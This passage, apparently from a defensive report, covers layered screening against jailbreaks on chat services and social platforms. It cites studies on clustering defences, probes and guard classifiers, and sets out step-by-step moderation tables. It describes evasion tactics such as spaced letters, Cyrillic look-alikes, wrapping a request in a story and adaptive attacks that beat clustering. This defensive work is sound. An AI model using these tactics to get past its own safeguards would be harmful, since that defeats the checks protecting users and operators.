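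Sabolić, Basani and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking*, tested a similar design against repeated attempts. Once a group contained five requests, a second model classified the group as a whole, and if the result was harmful, the system blocked every later request that fell into that group. On 35 harmful requests, the success rate of one automated attack fell from 77 to 0 per cent, and that of another fell from 80 to 9 per cent. The grouping also stopped repeated attempts with random noise of the kind Hughes and colleagues used. But attackers who adapted to the grouping nearly always got through, and could also increase the number of harmless users it blocked.

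Even without an attack, the grouping raised the share of harmless users' requests that the system blocked from 0.35 to 3.5 per cent. An innocent question can be placed in a blocked group just because it is about the same subject. Sabolić and colleagues suggest that better instructions for the second model might lower the figure. Until then, an operator would do better to send requests in these groups to a stronger check than to refuse them.

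The operator should group the cleaned copies of respelled requests, because heavy spacing or look-alike characters could give the same request a quite different embedding. Searching only for exact duplicates would miss randomly scrambled versions, which still differ from one another after simple cleaning.

Giving the same text the same verdict every time also prevents a sender from resubmitting it until a check with some randomness lets it through. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated attempts generally helped senders more against a self-check generated along with each answer than against a separate check with a fixed verdict. They did not measure how many harmless requests the separate check would refuse.

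Probes that read the request come close to this ideal. *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026) moved probes between computing set-ups that round numbers slightly differently. In 1,392 comparisons, the probes' accuracy on prompts never changed by more than 0.47 points. Their accuracy on text the model was writing changed in 74 per cent of comparisons, by up to 2.35 points, because the rounding differences led the model to write different words.

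A fixed verdict applies only to one exact text, though, so it helps against respelling only where cleaning turns the variants back into the same message.

### An order of operations for a chat service

A sensible order puts cheap checks before expensive ones and leaves penalties for accounts until last. For a general chat service, it could look like this:

| Step | What the service does | Failure to watch for |
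|---|---|---|
| 1 | Keeps the original message and makes a cleaned copy for screening | Cleaning damages code, formulas or other languages, and the filter flags words the sender never wrote |
| 2 | Runs a probe on the original and a small guard classifier on both copies | Typos near the end hide a request from the probe, or harmless odd spelling floods the next step |
| 3 | Sends anything flagged to a stronger classifier with its randomness turned off | The stronger classifier shares a tokenizer or training data with the guard and misses the same messages |
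| 4 | Lets the model answer the original, and judges request and answer together as it writes | The user has already seen part of a harmful answer when the classifier stops it |
| 5 | Groups suspicious requests across accounts and gives new members of a group the stronger check | Harmless users who ask about the same subject face delays or refusals |
| 6 | Slows down accounts after several confirmed violations | People with unusual spelling collect wrongful refusals, while determined senders open new accounts |

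A user of the service that must not reveal film endings asks how a certain film ends and spaces out the letters of "ending". Cleaning restores the word, the guard flags the cleaned copy, and the stronger classifier confirms that the service should refuse. The user tries again with a Cyrillic letter, but cleaning produces the same text, so the verdict is the same. The user then sends the request for a story about vegetables. It has no altered characters for step 1 to repair and may pass steps 2 and 3, but in step 4 the classifier receives both the request and the story. If the user then tries twenty rewordings from three accounts, step 5 can connect them.

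The probe in step 2 uses the answering model's activations, so the model has to process the message before the service decides whether to answer. To plan for step 3, an operator can start from Anthropic's figures, which imply that in a million exchanges the probe would pass on about 55,000 and the system would refuse about 500. Those rates are for one company's traffic and cover only weapons, so an operator that forbids more subjects should expect higher rates.

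### An order of operations for a social platform

A social platform has no model's answer to check, and its human readers can understand code words that were not in a classifier's training data. But it has more time to act, because it can still limit a post's spread an hour after it appears, while a chat service has to decide before the user reads the answer.

| Step | What the platform does | Failure to watch for |
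|---|---|---|
| 1 | Collects the text from captions, hashtags, pictures and speech | The program that reads pictures or speech makes mistakes, or skips a channel altogether |
| 2 | Cleans a copy by the rules of the post's language and screens both copies | Joined words cause false matches, and Chinese homophones pass unchanged |
| 3 | Has a language model or a moderator judge each flagged post as a whole | The reviewer treats the respelling as proof of bad intent and removes lawful posts about health or sexuality |
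| 4 | Compares new posts with ones that moderators have removed | News reports and complaints match because they quote the removed post |
| 5 | Restricts accounts after confirmed violations, not after flags | One misunderstood subject produces many "violations" for the same person |
| 6 | Has people read a random sample of the posts that passed | Reviewers from outside a community overlook its new code words |

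Step 3 matters most for people like the TikTok creators who respell words to discuss lawful subjects, because a reviewer who reads the whole post can tell a warning about sexual assault from a threat.

The evidence for step 4 is indirect, because Brown et al. and Sabolić et al. grouped requests to language models, not public posts. Thousands of people may share the same joke or news story within an hour, so similarity alone is a much weaker sign of evasion on a platform. The platform can instead compare new posts only with removed ones, which someone has already judged, and send each match to step 3 rather than deleting it automatically.

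Harmful posts found in step 6 show which earlier step to improve. The cleaning in step 2 needs work if most of them contain look-alike characters, and the reviewing in step 3 needs work if most contain code words.
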